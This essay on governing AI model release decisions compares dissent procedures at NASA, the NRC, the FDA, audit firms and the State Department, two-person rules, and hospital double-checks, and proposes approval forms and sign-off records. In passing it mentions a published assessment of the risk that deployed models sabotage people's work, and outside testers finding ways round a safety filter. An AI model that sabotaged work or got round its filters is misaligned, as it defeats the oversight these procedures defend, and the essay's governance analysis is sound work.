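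The joint statement of facts would have been useful the night before the Challenger launch, when the two sides never agreed on what the earlier flights showed. But NASA also requires a "clear and sound rationale", and Hyde and colleagues tell engineers that the process is "data-driven", so a strict manager could still have rejected Boisjoly's objection because he lacked numbers.

NASA's policy lets an engineer disagree with a decision and still support it. But the policy provides for a record only when someone asks for a Formal Dissent, so that engineer's disagreement may never be written down.

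Staff were still using the procedure in 2025. That July, the aviation magazine Flying reported that more than 280 current and former NASA employees had addressed a letter of formal dissent to the interim administrator, Sean Duffy, about "rapid and wasteful changes" that the White House had ordered. The administration dismissed their complaints. Appeals work by reaching a more senior person who is less committed to the decision, but these employees were already appealing to the head of the agency. Reviewers at an AI company would be in the same position if the chief executive were pushing for a launch.

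### The nuclear regulator's two procedures

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects nuclear reactors, has one procedure for objecting to a document before the agency issues it and another for challenging a position it has already taken.

The earlier of these, non-concurrence, is the closest existing model for an AI company's approval gate. An NRC (2020) directive, still in place when former officials discussed the process in 2025, allows employees to object to a document if they wrote it, contributed to it, reviewed it or are on the list of people who must agree to it. They normally have to talk to their supervisor first. If that doesn't settle the matter, they fill in a form with their reasons, the possible effect on the agency's work and what they would do instead, and the supervisor adds comments.

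A coordinator then summarizes the issues, and the employee corrects the summary until both accept it, so that the agency answers the objection the employee actually made. If the employee has asked for a written evaluation, the coordinator records what the agency changed and why it reached its decision, in enough detail for an independent reader to follow. A senior manager, normally the one above the person who will sign the document, must approve the response.

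The signer usually waits until this process is finished before signing the document. In rare cases the signer may sign early, but only after consulting the head of the office that runs the process. Managers should move deadlines where necessary, and they must not hold the objector accountable for the delay.

The completed form also goes back to everyone on the list, and anyone who has already agreed may withdraw their agreement. This is probably the best feature of the process. Under a rule like this, Google's senior leaders would have received the reviewers' original objection to Bard as well as the edited assessment.

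Two other features would be mistakes to copy. An employee who disagrees may ask to come off the list instead of objecting, and the agency then deletes their entry from the official copy. The supervisor has to tell the signer about the disagreement, but someone who reads the document later won't know that a name is missing. The official copy also doesn't show that someone objected if they eventually agreed. The NRC keeps the form, and its staff can normally read it, but anyone judging an AI release would want the approval itself to show that a reviewer changed their mind and what persuaded them.

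The NRC's other procedure, the differing professional opinion, covers decisions the agency has already made. Both employees and contractors can use it, and they can remain anonymous. A panel examines the issue, a senior official decides, and the filer can appeal to the agency's top manager. A similar procedure at an AI company would come too late to affect the launch, but it would suit complaints that a danger threshold is in the wrong place or that new evidence has undermined a recent approval.

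### Drug reviewers, auditors and diplomats

A US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulation on administrative files lets any employee who works on a matter add a signed and dated memorandum of their own views to the file. Official recommendations must describe significant differences of opinion and how the agency resolved them. Once somebody has finished and signed a document, nobody may alter or remove it, so a manager who disagrees has to write a separate one.

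In 2016, the head of the FDA's drug centre, Janet Woodcock, approved eteplirsen, a drug for a fatal muscle-wasting disease, over the objections of her reviewers. They thought the main study, of twelve boys, had not shown that the drug was likely to help. Ellis Unger, a senior official who had overseen the review, appealed, but the FDA's commissioner let the approval stand. The agency published memoranda from both sides, so readers can see that the reviewers did not unanimously support the approval.

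*Differing Views Program Improvement Project* (Harrison, 2018) reviewed the NRC's two procedures and compared them with those of other organisations. At the FDA's drug centre, a decision-maker who went against a recommendation had to explain why in a memorandum. The centre's staff survey results improved after it made differing opinions much more visible. The comparison, which drew on consultants' work from 2013, doesn't show that visibility caused the improvement, but it gives some reason to doubt that publicising disagreement damages morale.

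American auditors have a similar duty. Under the documentation standard of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which regulates the audits of listed companies, an audit team must record disagreements about its final conclusions on significant matters and the basis for resolving them. A team member who still disagrees with those conclusions should document that. Under the international standard on managing audit quality, the lead partner may not date the audit report until the team has resolved its differences of opinion. A difference is resolved once somebody with authority has decided the question, so the report may still go out over a member's objection. Investors see only the final opinion and cannot tell whether anyone on the team disagreed with it.

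The State Department's Dissent Channel, which dates from the Vietnam War, is closer to a reporting procedure. Under its rules in the early 2020s, American employees could send a message about foreign policy to the department's Policy Planning Staff, which would acknowledge it within two working days and normally reply within 30 to 60 working days. The policy continued in the meantime. In July 2021, 23 staff at the embassy in Kabul used the channel to warn that the Afghan government could soon collapse. Antony Blinken, the secretary of state, later said he had read their cable and responded. Kabul fell about a month after they sent it, before 30 working days had passed.

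Employees who follow the channel's rules can still face hostility from politicians. In 2017, about 1,000 employees signed a dissent against President Trump's restrictions on travel from several mainly Muslim countries. His press secretary said they should "either get with the program or they can go".

| Procedure | Who may use it | Who must answer | Does the decision wait? | Who can read the file |
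|---|---|---|---|---|
| NASA's Formal Dissent | Anyone at NASA | The next level of management, then higher levels on appeal | No general rule | The dissenter and senior managers |
| NRC's non-concurrence | People who wrote, contributed to or reviewed the document | A senior manager, normally above the document's signer | Yes, with rare exceptions | Usually all staff; the public if managers agree |
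| NRC's differing professional opinion | Employees and contractors | A senior official, after a panel has reported | No, it is already in force | The public, if the filer wants this and managers agree |
| FDA's administrative file | Employees who work on the matter | The officials who make the decision | No general rule | Agency staff, and often the public after a drug approval |
| Audit documentation | Members of the audit team | The lead partner | Yes, under the international standard | The audit firm and its inspectors |
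| State Department's Dissent Channel | American employees | The Policy Planning Staff | No | Senior officials |

### What happened to people who objected

The NRC has studied its own procedures more openly than most organisations, and some of the results are discouraging. Government Executive's *Staffers at Nuclear Regulatory Commission Report Backlash After Dissent* (2014) reported on the agency's 2013 survey of employees who had filed non-concurrences. Of those who responded:

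- 75% said they had received poor performance reviews afterwards
- 63% felt excluded from work activities
- 25% thought managers had passed them over for promotion
- 25% said supervisors or colleagues had verbally abused them
- 32% said the agency had fully considered their views before deciding

An NRC spokesman replied that not all objections end badly, citing a division chief who had filed one that January and still had his job. One manager keeping his job is weak evidence against a survey, but the survey also has serious limits. It recorded what people believed had happened to them. People with a grievance may also have been more willing to respond, although frightened people may have been less willing.

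The number of respondents also matters, and the agency has not wanted to reveal it. NRC's *Response to Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) Request* (2018) contains an internal study of reprisals with the sample sizes and many of the percentages blacked out. When Dave Lochbaum of the Union of Concerned Scientists, which campaigns on nuclear safety, appealed, the NRC answered that very few people had used the procedures and that many of their names were already public, so a result of "all" or "none" would show how particular people had responded.

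Lochbaum (2018), in *NRC's Reprisal Study Reveals Safety Agency Has a Chilled Work Environment*, published one of the pages anyway, from a confidential source. It covers people who had filed differing professional opinions. The percentages for 2013 include 11% and 22%, which suggests nine respondents. Every figure for 2016 is either 0% or 100%, including the 100% who reported a negative consequence, so there may have been only one respondent that year. The number of non-concurrence filers behind the 75% figure remains unknown.

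Performance records give some support to the complaints. In 2010, the NRC's inspector general confirmed that several people who filed non-concurrences had received lower scores in their next appraisal, but could not establish that the filings were the cause. The NRC study found only about five formal reports of reprisal over three years. Reprisals may have been rare, or people who had already suffered for one complaint may have been reluctant to make another.

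Surveys of the whole workforce are more reliable because, according to Lochbaum, nearly 80% of staff usually responded. Their results are more mixed. The share who thought it was safe to speak up rose from 45% in 1998 to 77% in 2015, though it had barely moved since 2009. In 2015, about 62% said they would be willing to use the two procedures and about 15% said they would not. Of those unwilling, 82% were worried about negative consequences. That is roughly one in eight of all employees. About a third of staff believed that using the procedures harmed a person's career, and about half didn't know.

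An AI company might have a dozen reviewers at its approval gate, so its own surveys would run into the same problem as the NRC's. It could combine several years of responses before publishing them, or have an outsider collect them. The NRC's experience also suggests that a good form will not reassure reviewers by itself. The agency's written rules already forbade reprisals, and many staff were afraid anyway. (A later section covers legal protection.)

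### Internal critics at Anthropic

Anthropic has part of such a procedure, since internal feedback on each Risk Report reaches its executives, board and Long-Term Benefit Trust. The policy lets Anthropic use the feedback to improve the report but doesn't require anyone to answer it. If a researcher writes that the sabotage tests are too easy, the chief executive can read the comment, approve the report and forward both to the board without explaining why the comment didn't matter.

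In October 2025, Anthropic published a pilot report on the risk that its deployed models would sabotage people's work, together with separate reviews by its own Alignment Stress-Testing team and by METR. Both sets of reviewers accepted Anthropic's conclusion that the risk was very low, but they questioned some of the arguments and evidence. Publishing an internal team's criticism under the team's own name makes it much harder for a manager to soften it.

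It was a fairly easy test, though, because the critics agreed with the conclusion. The models were also already in use, so no review could have stopped their release. A harder test would come if an internal team concluded before a launch that the risk was too high, and the company had to decide whether to publish that finding.

Anthropic could follow up on such disputes in its Risk Reports. Its policy requires each report to discuss whether certain past decisions to use models internally still seem reasonable given new information. If the company included the objections raised at the time, it would gradually learn which of its critics tend to be right.

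### A form with five choices

NASA's three choices are a good start for an AI release form, but they don't cover reviewers who approve on condition that something changes, which is common, or those who have too little time or evidence to judge, which also happens. Adding a choice for each could bring the form to five.

| Choice | What the reviewer writes | What the decision-maker must do | How to count it |
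|---|---|---|---|
| Agree | Which model version and evidence they reviewed | Nothing more | Approval |
| Agree with conditions | Each condition, who must meet it and by when | Accept each condition, or refuse it in writing | Approval once someone has confirmed the conditions |
| Disagree but accept the decision | Why they disagree | Answer in writing | Disagreement, which doesn't delay the release |
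| Dissent | The harm they expect and what would change their mind | Answer in writing before release | Disagreement, and the release waits for the answer |
| Not enough time or evidence | What is missing and how long they need | Provide it, or explain in writing why the release can't wait | No judgement |

The third and fourth choices can reflect equally strong opinions. A reviewer who disagrees but accepts the decision is asking only for an accurate record. One who dissents wants somebody to reconsider the release and stop or change it.

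The effect of each choice depends on the reviewer's role. If an adviser dissents, the decision-maker can go ahead after responding to the dissent. An approver who dissents or says that the evidence is insufficient blocks the release unless the company's rules allow an override. Whoever orders an override should sign for it. An approver who disagrees but accepts the decision does not block the release.

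"Not enough time or evidence" may be the most useful choice. At Thiokol, it would have let the engineers say that they couldn't yet tell whether the seals would work, and it would have left the burden of proof with the people who wanted to launch. It also helps junior reviewers who find it easier to ask for two more days than to accuse colleagues of building something dangerous.

The company should not count an unreturned form as approval, because that would reward a launch team for sending out the evidence package late on a Friday.

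Conditions need more detail than reviewers usually give them. "Approved, subject to better monitoring" is almost impossible to enforce. A useful version might read: "The security team will switch on account-level monitoring before launch and show me a successful test. If it isn't working by Thursday, treat this as a dissent." The last sentence settles in advance what happens if the launch team runs out of time, when people are most tempted to reinterpret a condition.

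### The duty to answer

A form only gets the disagreement onto paper. What makes a decision-maker deal with it is having to reply, and the NRC's procedure supplies most of what a good reply needs:

1. Someone outside the launch team summarises the objection, and the reviewer confirms that the summary is fair.
2. The decision-maker writes down what the company has changed in response, if anything.
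3. For each point still in dispute, the decision-maker explains why the release should go ahead anyway and what later evidence would show that the reviewer was right.
4. The objection and the answer go to everyone who has already approved, and they may change their choice.
5. The board or another oversight body receives both documents.

The person who makes the decision should personally sign the answer to a warning, even if someone else drafts it. Lawyers and policy staff can write a fluent answer to almost any warning, but an executive who has to sign the statement "I have read this warning about cyberattacks and I think it is wrong" will probably read the warning first.

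The third step gives the reviewer something to check later. Suppose a reviewer dissents because users could get round a safety filter, and the executive answers that the company's testers failed to do so in 200 hours of trying. Before launch, they could agree to count the reviewer as right if outsiders find a reliable way round the filter within 60 days after it. Either way, the company will learn more about how far to trust its testers.

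An answer doesn't have to persuade the reviewer. Employees at the NRC can finish the process by agreeing, by continuing to object, or by accepting some of the changes while continuing to object. In each case, they still have to do their work on the document. Requiring everyone to agree in the end would invite the same pressure that the form is meant to expose.

### Whether it would change anything

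Dissent can easily become a ritual. In his 1968 essay *How Could Vietnam Happen?*, the former White House official James Thomson described how President Johnson's advisers regularly invited George Ball, a senior diplomat who opposed the Vietnam War, to speak. Ball could feel that he had fought for what was right, and his colleagues could feel that they had heard the other side, but the escalation continued. The Project On Government Oversight (POGO) found few public cases where a dissent channel had led an agency to change or seriously reconsider a policy.

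Some of the people Harrison interviewed at the NRC said the agency would keep its procedures even if they never changed a decision, because it valued giving staff a formal way to express their views. Although this is kind to employees, it is a poor standard for a safety check. The number of objections is also a poor measure because, as Harrison points out, it can rise or fall for good or bad reasons. A company would learn more by counting how often an objection led to a new test, another safeguard or a delay.

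If the number of dissents that executives act on stayed at zero for long, it would be a warning sign. If a fair-minded executive would act on one dissent in ten, and the cases are independent, the chance of rejecting thirty in a row would be 0.9³⁰, or about 4%. One in ten is a guess, and dissents at some companies may be unusually weak, but a board that saw thirty straight rejections should ask to read a few of the rejected dissents.

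The complaint that these procedures are slow is better supported. Harrison collected more than 400 concerns about the NRC's two procedures, and the agency's tracking data confirmed the ones about delay. *Improving Nuclear Regulatory Commission Organizational Culture* (Lutz and Cole, 2025) reports on a workshop of former NRC commissioners, managers and staff. Participants considered the procedures critical to the agency's safety culture but wanted faster decisions, more ways to settle disputes informally and less effort on minor issues. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance, which organised the workshop, wants the NRC to license reactors more efficiently, so it had a reason to emphasise delay. Still, it is sensible to match the effort spent on a dispute to the danger involved.

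The average delay for an AI company could be small. If one release in ten drew a dissent and each answer took three working days, the average would be 0.3 working days per release, or 2.4 hours of an eight-hour day. Nearly all of the delay would fall on a few disputed launches, where the company is most impatient and a pause is most likely to be worthwhile. A fixed deadline for the answer would reassure both sides, as long as missing it delayed the launch rather than cancelling the objection.

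Keeping disagreement informal can waste time too. Hyde and colleagues describe three situations that cause what NASA engineers call "churn". In one, people delay a decision by threatening a dissent or failing to raise it promptly. In another, a dissenter keeps objecting after a full hearing. The most common, they say, is a decision that people keep arguing about because nobody has filed a Formal Dissent to settle it. They give no counts, and as officials who help run the process they may be inclined to see its advantages, but the pattern will be familiar to people who have sat through repeated meetings on the same decision.

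Company lawyers may also worry that if a model causes harm, a written warning that executives rejected could be the most damaging document in the case. This risk is real, and it could tempt a company to keep objections off the record or send them only to its lawyers in the hope of keeping them confidential. But people could still testify about those objections later. In *Musk v. Altman*, former employees and directors testified about incidents years earlier, and the company had to respond to their recollections. A careful answer recorded at the time of the decision is at least evidence that somebody considered the risk, and lacking a good answer is a more serious problem than having the objection on record.

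Sensible drafting rules reduce the legal risk without weakening the objection. The FDA forbids intemperate remarks and undocumented charges in its files, and the NRC asks objectors to use job titles instead of names. "The filter failed in 14 of 50 long conversations" is also more useful to a decision-maker than "Management is being reckless".

The form could also make a bad override look respectable. An executive might point to five careful choices, three dissents and a polite reply to each, and present the release as the product of vigorous debate. Managers could also lean on a dissenter to switch to "disagree but accept", which doesn't hold up the launch. Keeping both the first and final choices, as in the private ballot described earlier, would expose a late switch. (How to store these versions is a matter for the section on the sign-off record.)

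A company that publicly cites its internal review as evidence of safety should also publish how many reviewers made each of the five choices and how many conditions were still unmet at launch. For the ten reviewers at the start of this section, it would report four approvals, three conditional approvals, two disagreements and one reviewer who hadn't had time to judge.

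## Requiring two people to approve

Requiring a second approver guards against one person giving way under pressure, but it may not help if both approvers answer to the same chief executive. Banks, nuclear weapons programmes and software companies have long used two-person rules, mainly to stop one person from doing something the organisation forbids. At an AI company, both approvers may be under pressure to agree, because the people in charge usually want the launch to happen.

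### What two-person rules are for

The idea is older than nuclear weapons. *Two-Person Control* (Pedersen, 2017) describes a railway company that in 1855 carried gold from London towards Paris in safes with two locks, each with its own key. Thieves copied both keys with help from the company's staff. By 1914, an American safe-deposit company could open a customer's box only if the customer supplied a second key or combination. Banks apply the same principle when they require two officials to sign a large cheque.

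The US Department of Energy's *Two-Person Concept (TPC)* is meant to prevent any lone individual from having unrestricted access to a nuclear explosive. One of the department's orders also requires both people to have technical knowledge and be in a position to detect an incorrect or unauthorised step, so a guard who merely watches an engineer wouldn't qualify.

Software companies often have a second engineer review changes to the code that runs a live service. In October 2024, Anthropic published non-binding plans to combine such reviews with multi-party authorisation, so that nobody would have standing access to its models' weights. Pedersen describes a stricter experimental system in which two administrators must separately make the same change before it takes effect. When the researchers asked test users to plant a backdoor, no two did it the same way, so the system caught every attempt.

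These rules work because two people rarely attempt the same theft or sabotage at the same time, but they are much weaker against an instruction that reaches both people. According to the Nautilus Institute's *NC3 Decision Making*, practically every nuclear-armed state authorizes one leader to order the use of nuclear weapons. A two-person rule can stop a lone officer from launching a missile without orders, but when a valid order arrives, the system depends on both officers obeying it.

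Robbers in Northern Ireland exploited the same weakness in 2004 by taking hostages from the families of two Northern Bank officials, both of whom had keys to the vault. The officials let in the robbers after closing time, who left with £26.5 million. Pressure from an executive is far milder than a kidnapping, but an executive can also pressure both approvers at once. Some casinos reduce this risk by having people from unrelated organisations, who don't share a boss, watch the money count. These are often a cashier and a member of the state's gaming commission.

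The EU AI Act has a two-person rule for remote biometric identification, which usually means using facial recognition to identify people from a distance. Once the rule applies, an organisation using such a system may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. EU or national law can waive this for policing, migration, border control and asylum if lawmakers consider it disproportionate. Requiring separate verification is stricter than requiring only a second signature. But the two people may share a manager, and both judge the same match from the same software. The rule doesn't cover decisions to release a model.

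### The arithmetic of a second signature

Suppose each of two approvers wrongly signs for an unready model with probability q. If their errors are independent, the probability that both wrongly sign is q². Usually the errors are related, and the correlation r measures how closely. It is 0 if one approver's error tells you nothing about the other's, and 1 if they always make the same mistakes. The probability that both wrongly sign is then

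q² + r·q(1 − q)

The second term is the covariance of their errors, which measures how much more often both approvers are wrong than they would be if their errors were independent. The table uses q = 0.3 and the 200 unready models from the first section's example. One approver alone would let 60 of them through.

| Correlation r | Both wrongly sign | Unready models approved (of 200) | Chance that one wrongly signs if the other has |
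|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9% | 18 | 30% |
| 0.3 | 15.3% | about 31 | 51% |
| 0.6 | 21.6% | about 43 | 72% |
| 1 | 30% | 60 | 100% |

A shared manager, bonus, evidence package or deadline raises r, even if the approvers never speak to each other. In the earlier example, reviewers wrongly signed for 10% of unready models when they were free to refuse and 70% under pressure, and half of all reviews took place under pressure. Suppose that pressure always affects both approvers together, and that their errors are otherwise independent. Both then wrongly sign for 1% of unready models without pressure (0.1²) and 49% with it (0.7²), which averages 25%. Each approver's overall error rate is 40%, so if their errors were fully independent, both would wrongly sign for only 16% (0.4²). The shared pressure alone produces a correlation of about 0.38.

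In this example, adding a second approver removes 90% of the errors when approvers are not under pressure, but only 30% when they are. Two pressured approvers let through 49% of unready models, compared with 10% for one approver who is free to refuse. A company with one pressured approver would therefore gain more by removing the pressure than by adding a second pressured approver.

### What hospitals have learned from double-checking

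Outsiders can't measure r at an AI company, because that would take many releases that later proved to be mistakes. Hospitals provide better data. Many require two nurses to check a drug before a patient receives it, and researchers can count the errors that get past them.

The Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP), an American organisation, recommends independent double checks for selected high-risk drugs. ISMP's *Independent Double Checks* defines a check as independent if each person works out the answer without knowing what the other found. If a nurse holds up a syringe and says, "This is 5 units of insulin, can you check it?", the colleague already knows what to expect, and researchers call this a primed check.

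In the most favourable studies ISMP cites, double-checking caught up to 95% of errors, enough to cut an error rate of 10% to 0.5%. In one simulation that ISMP also cites, double-checking caught only 33% of dosing errors, compared with 9% for a single check. In another, a second nurse caught 15% of wrong-patient errors with an ordinary checklist and 80% with one that specifically prompted them to verify the patient's identity. A second approver would probably also do better if asked a specific question, such as "Which test covers long conversations?", than if asked to confirm that the testing was adequate.

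There is little clear evidence that double-checking medication helps in ordinary wards. *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (2019) reviewed 13 studies, three of them of good quality. Only one of those three linked double-checking to fewer errors, and none of the 13 measured whether it reduced harm to patients. *Oncology nurses’ beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* describes a classic comparison that found 2.12 errors per 1,000 doses with double-checking and 2.98 with single-checking. Double-checking therefore avoided about one error per 1,160 doses, an effect the original researchers doubted was clinically important.

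The results are weak partly because nurses seldom check independently. Researchers at a children's hospital in Sydney watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses. Hospital policy required an independent double-check for 3,563 of them. Nurses checked 36 of those doses independently (1%) and did a primed check on 92.5%, so a hospital that looked only at its records would have seen excellent compliance. Counting any departure from the prescription, the manufacturer's instructions or hospital policy as an error, there were 72 errors per 100 doses with a double-check and 71 per 100 without a complete one. The researchers didn't control which doses were double-checked, so the others may have been easier.

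Optional checks looked more useful. When nurses asked for a double-check that the policy didn't require, the error rate was 29 per 100 doses, compared with 37 when they didn't ask. They may have asked when they were unsure, which is when a second opinion is most valuable. An AI company could require a second signature and also let any approver call in another expert.

In a randomised trial published in March 2026, 82 nurses from two children's hospitals did simulated drug rounds with planted errors. Nurses checking alone caught 66.3% of the errors, and pairs whose members checked separately caught 77.7%. If the two nurses' misses had been statistically independent, with each missing 33.7% of errors, the pairs would have missed only about 11%. They missed 22.3%, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.49 under the formula above. Some of that may reflect reduced effort, because early-career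 nurses caught fewer errors as the first of two checkers than they did alone. Pairing produced no significant improvement for nurses with less than five years' experience, while detection by experienced nurses rose from 63.2% to 82.5%.

Even when two people check independently, both can miss an error that comes from their surroundings. ISMP contrasts a slip in one person's arithmetic, which a colleague is unlikely to repeat, with an error caused by a confusing label, which can mislead both. An AI evidence package can mislead two approvers in the same way. If the test suite contains no long conversations, they can read every page separately and both miss a safety filter that fails after an hour of chat.

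Time pressure makes double-checking even less reliable. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, reviewed 14 studies and found that nurses skipped or shortened checks because of interruptions, heavy workloads and the lack of a second nurse. In *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations*, 29 errors that nurses could still have caught at the double-check reached the simulated patient. In 14 of those cases, the nurses had checked the step that was wrong. The count may leave out errors that nurses did catch, so it isn't a failure rate, but the 14 cases show that people in a hurry can check a step and still miss the error in it.

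Release decisions depend more on judgement than on arithmetic, so evidence about doctors checking each other's work may be more relevant. AJMC's *Physician crosschecking reduces adverse events in emergency departments* describes a randomised trial of 1,680 patients in six emergency departments, in which doctors systematically checked one another's cases. Adverse events fell, but Bejaimal and Cheung (2018), in *Systematic crosschecking between emergency physicians may decrease adverse events*, note that this was mainly because there were fewer near misses. A second expert can evidently help with complicated decisions, but the evidence that this prevents serious harm is weaker.

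### The second auditor

Auditing has a procedure much closer to an approval gate. *AS 1220*, a standard of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, requires an American audit to have an engagement quality reviewer as well as the partner who leads it. The reviewer evaluates the team's significant judgements and conclusions, and the firm cannot issue the report without the reviewer's approval.

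The PCAOB also expects the reviewer, before approving, to question the lead partner and other team members, read their files, and evaluate whether those files support the conclusions and show a proper response to significant risks. Someone who recently led the same client's audit must normally wait two years before reviewing it, which reduces the temptation to defend their own earlier decisions.

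The reviewer's judgment is still far from independent of the lead partner's. The reviewer usually works for the same firm, which wants to keep the client, and relies largely on files the audit team assembled. The reviewer also hears the lead partner's reasoning before finishing the review, so this is a primed check by hospital standards.

Inspectors criticised 42% of the firms they inspected in 2022 over how they carried out these reviews, according to Compliance Week's *PCAOB*. The figure counts firms rather than individual reviews, so the share of bad reviews could be much lower. It shows that a formal veto and a detailed job description don't guarantee a careful second look, though not that audits would be just as good without a reviewer. Auditors at least have a regulator that inspects how the second approver did the job, which AI companies mostly lack.

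### The adviser who endorsed Nimrod's safety case

A reviewer from a different organisation can fail too. In September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in mid-air, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the British government's Nimrod Review (2009), concluded that escaped fuel had probably ignited on a very hot pipe. A safety case finished shortly before the accident should have exposed the danger.

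BAE Systems prepared the safety case for the Ministry of Defence team in charge of the aircraft. Haddon-Cave found that BAE had left about 40% of the hazards open and another 30% unclassified, without making this clear to the ministry. The team also had an independent adviser, the defence technology company QinetiQ. By Haddon-Cave's account, QinetiQ failed to read BAE's reports or otherwise check its work, but supported the safety case anyway.

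QinetiQ was a separate company with its own managers, so it was formally more independent of BAE's engineers than a colleague would have been. But the ministry's team was its customer, and Haddon-Cave thought QinetiQ had been too compliant. (A later section covers a related problem with Boeing's delegated inspectors.) He also found a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for some 30 years. A shared belief like this can raise the correlation between two reviewers' judgments as much as a shared manager can.

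An endorsement from someone who hasn't read the evidence is no evidence of safety. It can also do harm, because officials who might have read the safety case more carefully could instead point to an independent adviser who was satisfied with it.

### What a useful second approver needs

These cases suggest four conditions:

- **A separate reporting line.** Someone other than the first approver, or the first approver's boss, decides the second approver's pay, promotion and dismissal.
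- **Separate reading of the evidence.** The second approver reads the raw results as well as the summary, and can order at least one test that the launch team didn't choose.
- **An answer before seeing the other one.** Both approvers submit a decision and reasons before either learns what the other thinks.
- **Power to block.** A refusal stops the release, and nobody can get round it by finding a substitute, as Thiokol did when Kilminster signed after McDonald refused.

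None of these conditions is enough alone. QinetiQ had a separate reporting line but didn't read the material, and an audit reviewer can have a veto and still depend on the team's files. The third condition is probably the easiest to meet, since two sealed answers take almost no extra effort once both people have read the package.

Anthropic's pairing of its chief executive with its Responsible Scaling Officer only partly meets these conditions. The table uses version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, the newest version the company listed as of 2 December 2026.

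| Condition | The officer's position under the policy |
|---|---|
| Separate reporting line | No rule on who appoints the officer, sets their pay or can remove them |
| Separate reading of the evidence | The officer receives the same Risk Report and feedback as the chief executive, with no duty to order other tests |
| An answer before seeing the other one | No rule on who answers first or whether they confer |
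| Power to block | Both must approve the report, but there is no procedure for a disagreement |

The internal feedback helps with the second condition because it shows both approvers criticism that the report's drafters might have left out. However, Anthropic also makes the officer responsible for carrying out the policy, allocating enough resources to it and interpreting it in unclear cases. An officer who approves a report on the company's safeguards is therefore partly judging their own work.

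The officer's standing in the company also matters. In October 2024, the post passed from Sam McCandlish to Jared Kaplan, both co-founders. A co-founder can probably defy a chief executive more easily than an ordinary employee can. But Kaplan was also the chief science officer, and someone who leads the research behind the models has his own reasons to want them released. Founders also tend to own shares, which gives both approvers a stake in the company's commercial success. When Anthropic relies heavily on comparisons with competitors, it also requires approval by the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which brings in people further removed from the launch.

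Anthropic could fix some of this without reorganising. The chief executive and the officer could each send a written decision to the board before discussing the report, and the policy could state that a disagreement counts as a refusal until the board has considered it. The officer could also have a budget to commission tests from people outside the team that wrote the report.

Someone would still need to check that the approvers followed these rules. In *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) examine how an internal auditor who reports directly to the board could review release gates and override controls. They expect audits of governance to cost less and disrupt releases less than audits of the models themselves. Such an auditor could find out whether the second approver opened the test results before signing, but would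 not approve the release themselves.

### Delay and diluted responsibility

At the Sydney hospital, each double-check took the second nurse an average of 6.4 minutes. The researchers estimated that this added up to about 133 nurse-hours a day and A$2.7 million a year. An AI company releases far fewer models than a hospital gives doses, so the total time and cost would be small. If both approvers read the evidence at the same time, the second need not delay the release much.

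A second approver might also refuse a model that is ready. In the first section's example, reviewers refused 2% of ready models. Two approvers erring independently at that rate would refuse nearly 4%, or about 32 of the 800 ready models instead of 16. With q = 0.3 and independent errors, they would also let through 18 unready models instead of 60. Delaying 16 more ready models to stop 42 more unready ones seems a good trade if the possible harm is severe, but it is a worse one for a minor update to a model that people already use safely.

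A company could shorten delays by training several approvers and accepting any two. The organisation that runs the internet's address system does something similar with its recovery key. Seven trusted people each hold a share of the key, and any five can restore it. For a release, though, this would let the launch team pick the two people most likely to agree. A rota fixed before testing begins would avoid that.

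Diluted responsibility is harder to deal with, because each approver may assume the other will catch any mistake. ISMP lists this among the common reasons double-checks fail, along with excessive trust in a colleague and deference to authority. In the 2026 trial, early-career nurses caught errors at a 26% higher rate when checking alone than when checking first in a pair. An approver at an AI company might also check less carefully, particularly if the other approver is the chief executive.

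If the approvers split the work by subject, with one responsible for biological risks and the other for hacking, each risk has only one approver even though the file shows two signatures. Specialists can still divide the detailed work, as long as both approvers sign for the whole release and each explains in their own words why its most serious risk is acceptable.

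## What the sign-off record should hold and how to read it

To judge a signature on a release, a later reader needs to know what material the approver had, how long they had it and what changes they asked for. Most of this information already passes through the company's computers during a release, but the company has to keep it in one place and stop people from rewriting it. Even then, a reader can easily conclude too much from it.

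### Tying a signature to a model

The US Food and Drug Administration sets rules for electronic signatures on records that drug makers and other regulated companies must keep. *Electronic Records; Electronic Signatures* (Code of Federal Regulations, 1997) requires a signed record to show the signer's printed name, the date and time, and the meaning of the signature, such as review, approval, responsibility or authorship. AI companies are most likely to leave out the meaning. An engineer may sign because she wrote the risk analysis, while a director may sign to accept the risk, and a list of names alone doesn't show this difference. The five choices on the response form described earlier could serve as the possible meanings.

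The same rules require companies to link each signature to its record so that nobody can easily move it to another. For a model release, a company can do this with a hash, a short code that a computer calculates from a file. The same file always produces the same code, and changing one character produces a different one. If the record contains the hash of the frozen model's weights, an auditor can check whether customers received the model that the approver signed for.

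The same weights can behave quite differently with new instructions or without a filter, so the record also needs a separate hash of the launch conditions, covering the settings, the safeguards and the list of customers who get access.

Two further rules in the Code of Federal Regulations would suit an approval gate. The first is that a signature must belong to one person, and the system must prevent anyone else from using it without an accomplice. This would stop a launch manager from clicking "approve" for a colleague on holiday. The second is that the software must enforce the order of steps where appropriate. A release system could reject a signature from someone who hasn't opened the evidence package, and block the model's release until every approver has signed.

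None of this applies to AI companies' release decisions, although the companies have similar tools. OpenAI lists multi-party approval and detailed logging among its protections for unreleased model weights, but its *Frontier Governance Framework* doesn't require either for release approvals.

### An entry, field by field

The entry below is for one approver at an invented company, which launched its model at 11:00 on Wednesday 10 March.

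| Field | What belongs in it | Invented entry |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Name, build and hash of the frozen weights | Heron 3, build 412; hash begins 9f3a |
| Launch conditions | Customers, features and safeguards, with a hash of the settings | Paying customers; image uploads off; filter for dangerous requests on; hash begins 51d0 |
| Evidence version | Version, length and hash of the evidence package | Version 6, 240 pages; hash begins c7e2 |
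| Arrival and opening | When the approver received and first opened it, and which earlier versions they had read | Arrived Tuesday 16:10; opened 18:45; no earlier version read |
| First answer | The approver's choice and reason before any discussion | Tuesday 21:05: not enough time or evidence; "I need two days for the long-conversation results" |
| Deadline | Who set it, and any request to move it | Launch director set it on 22 February and refused the approver's request on Tuesday at 21:40 |
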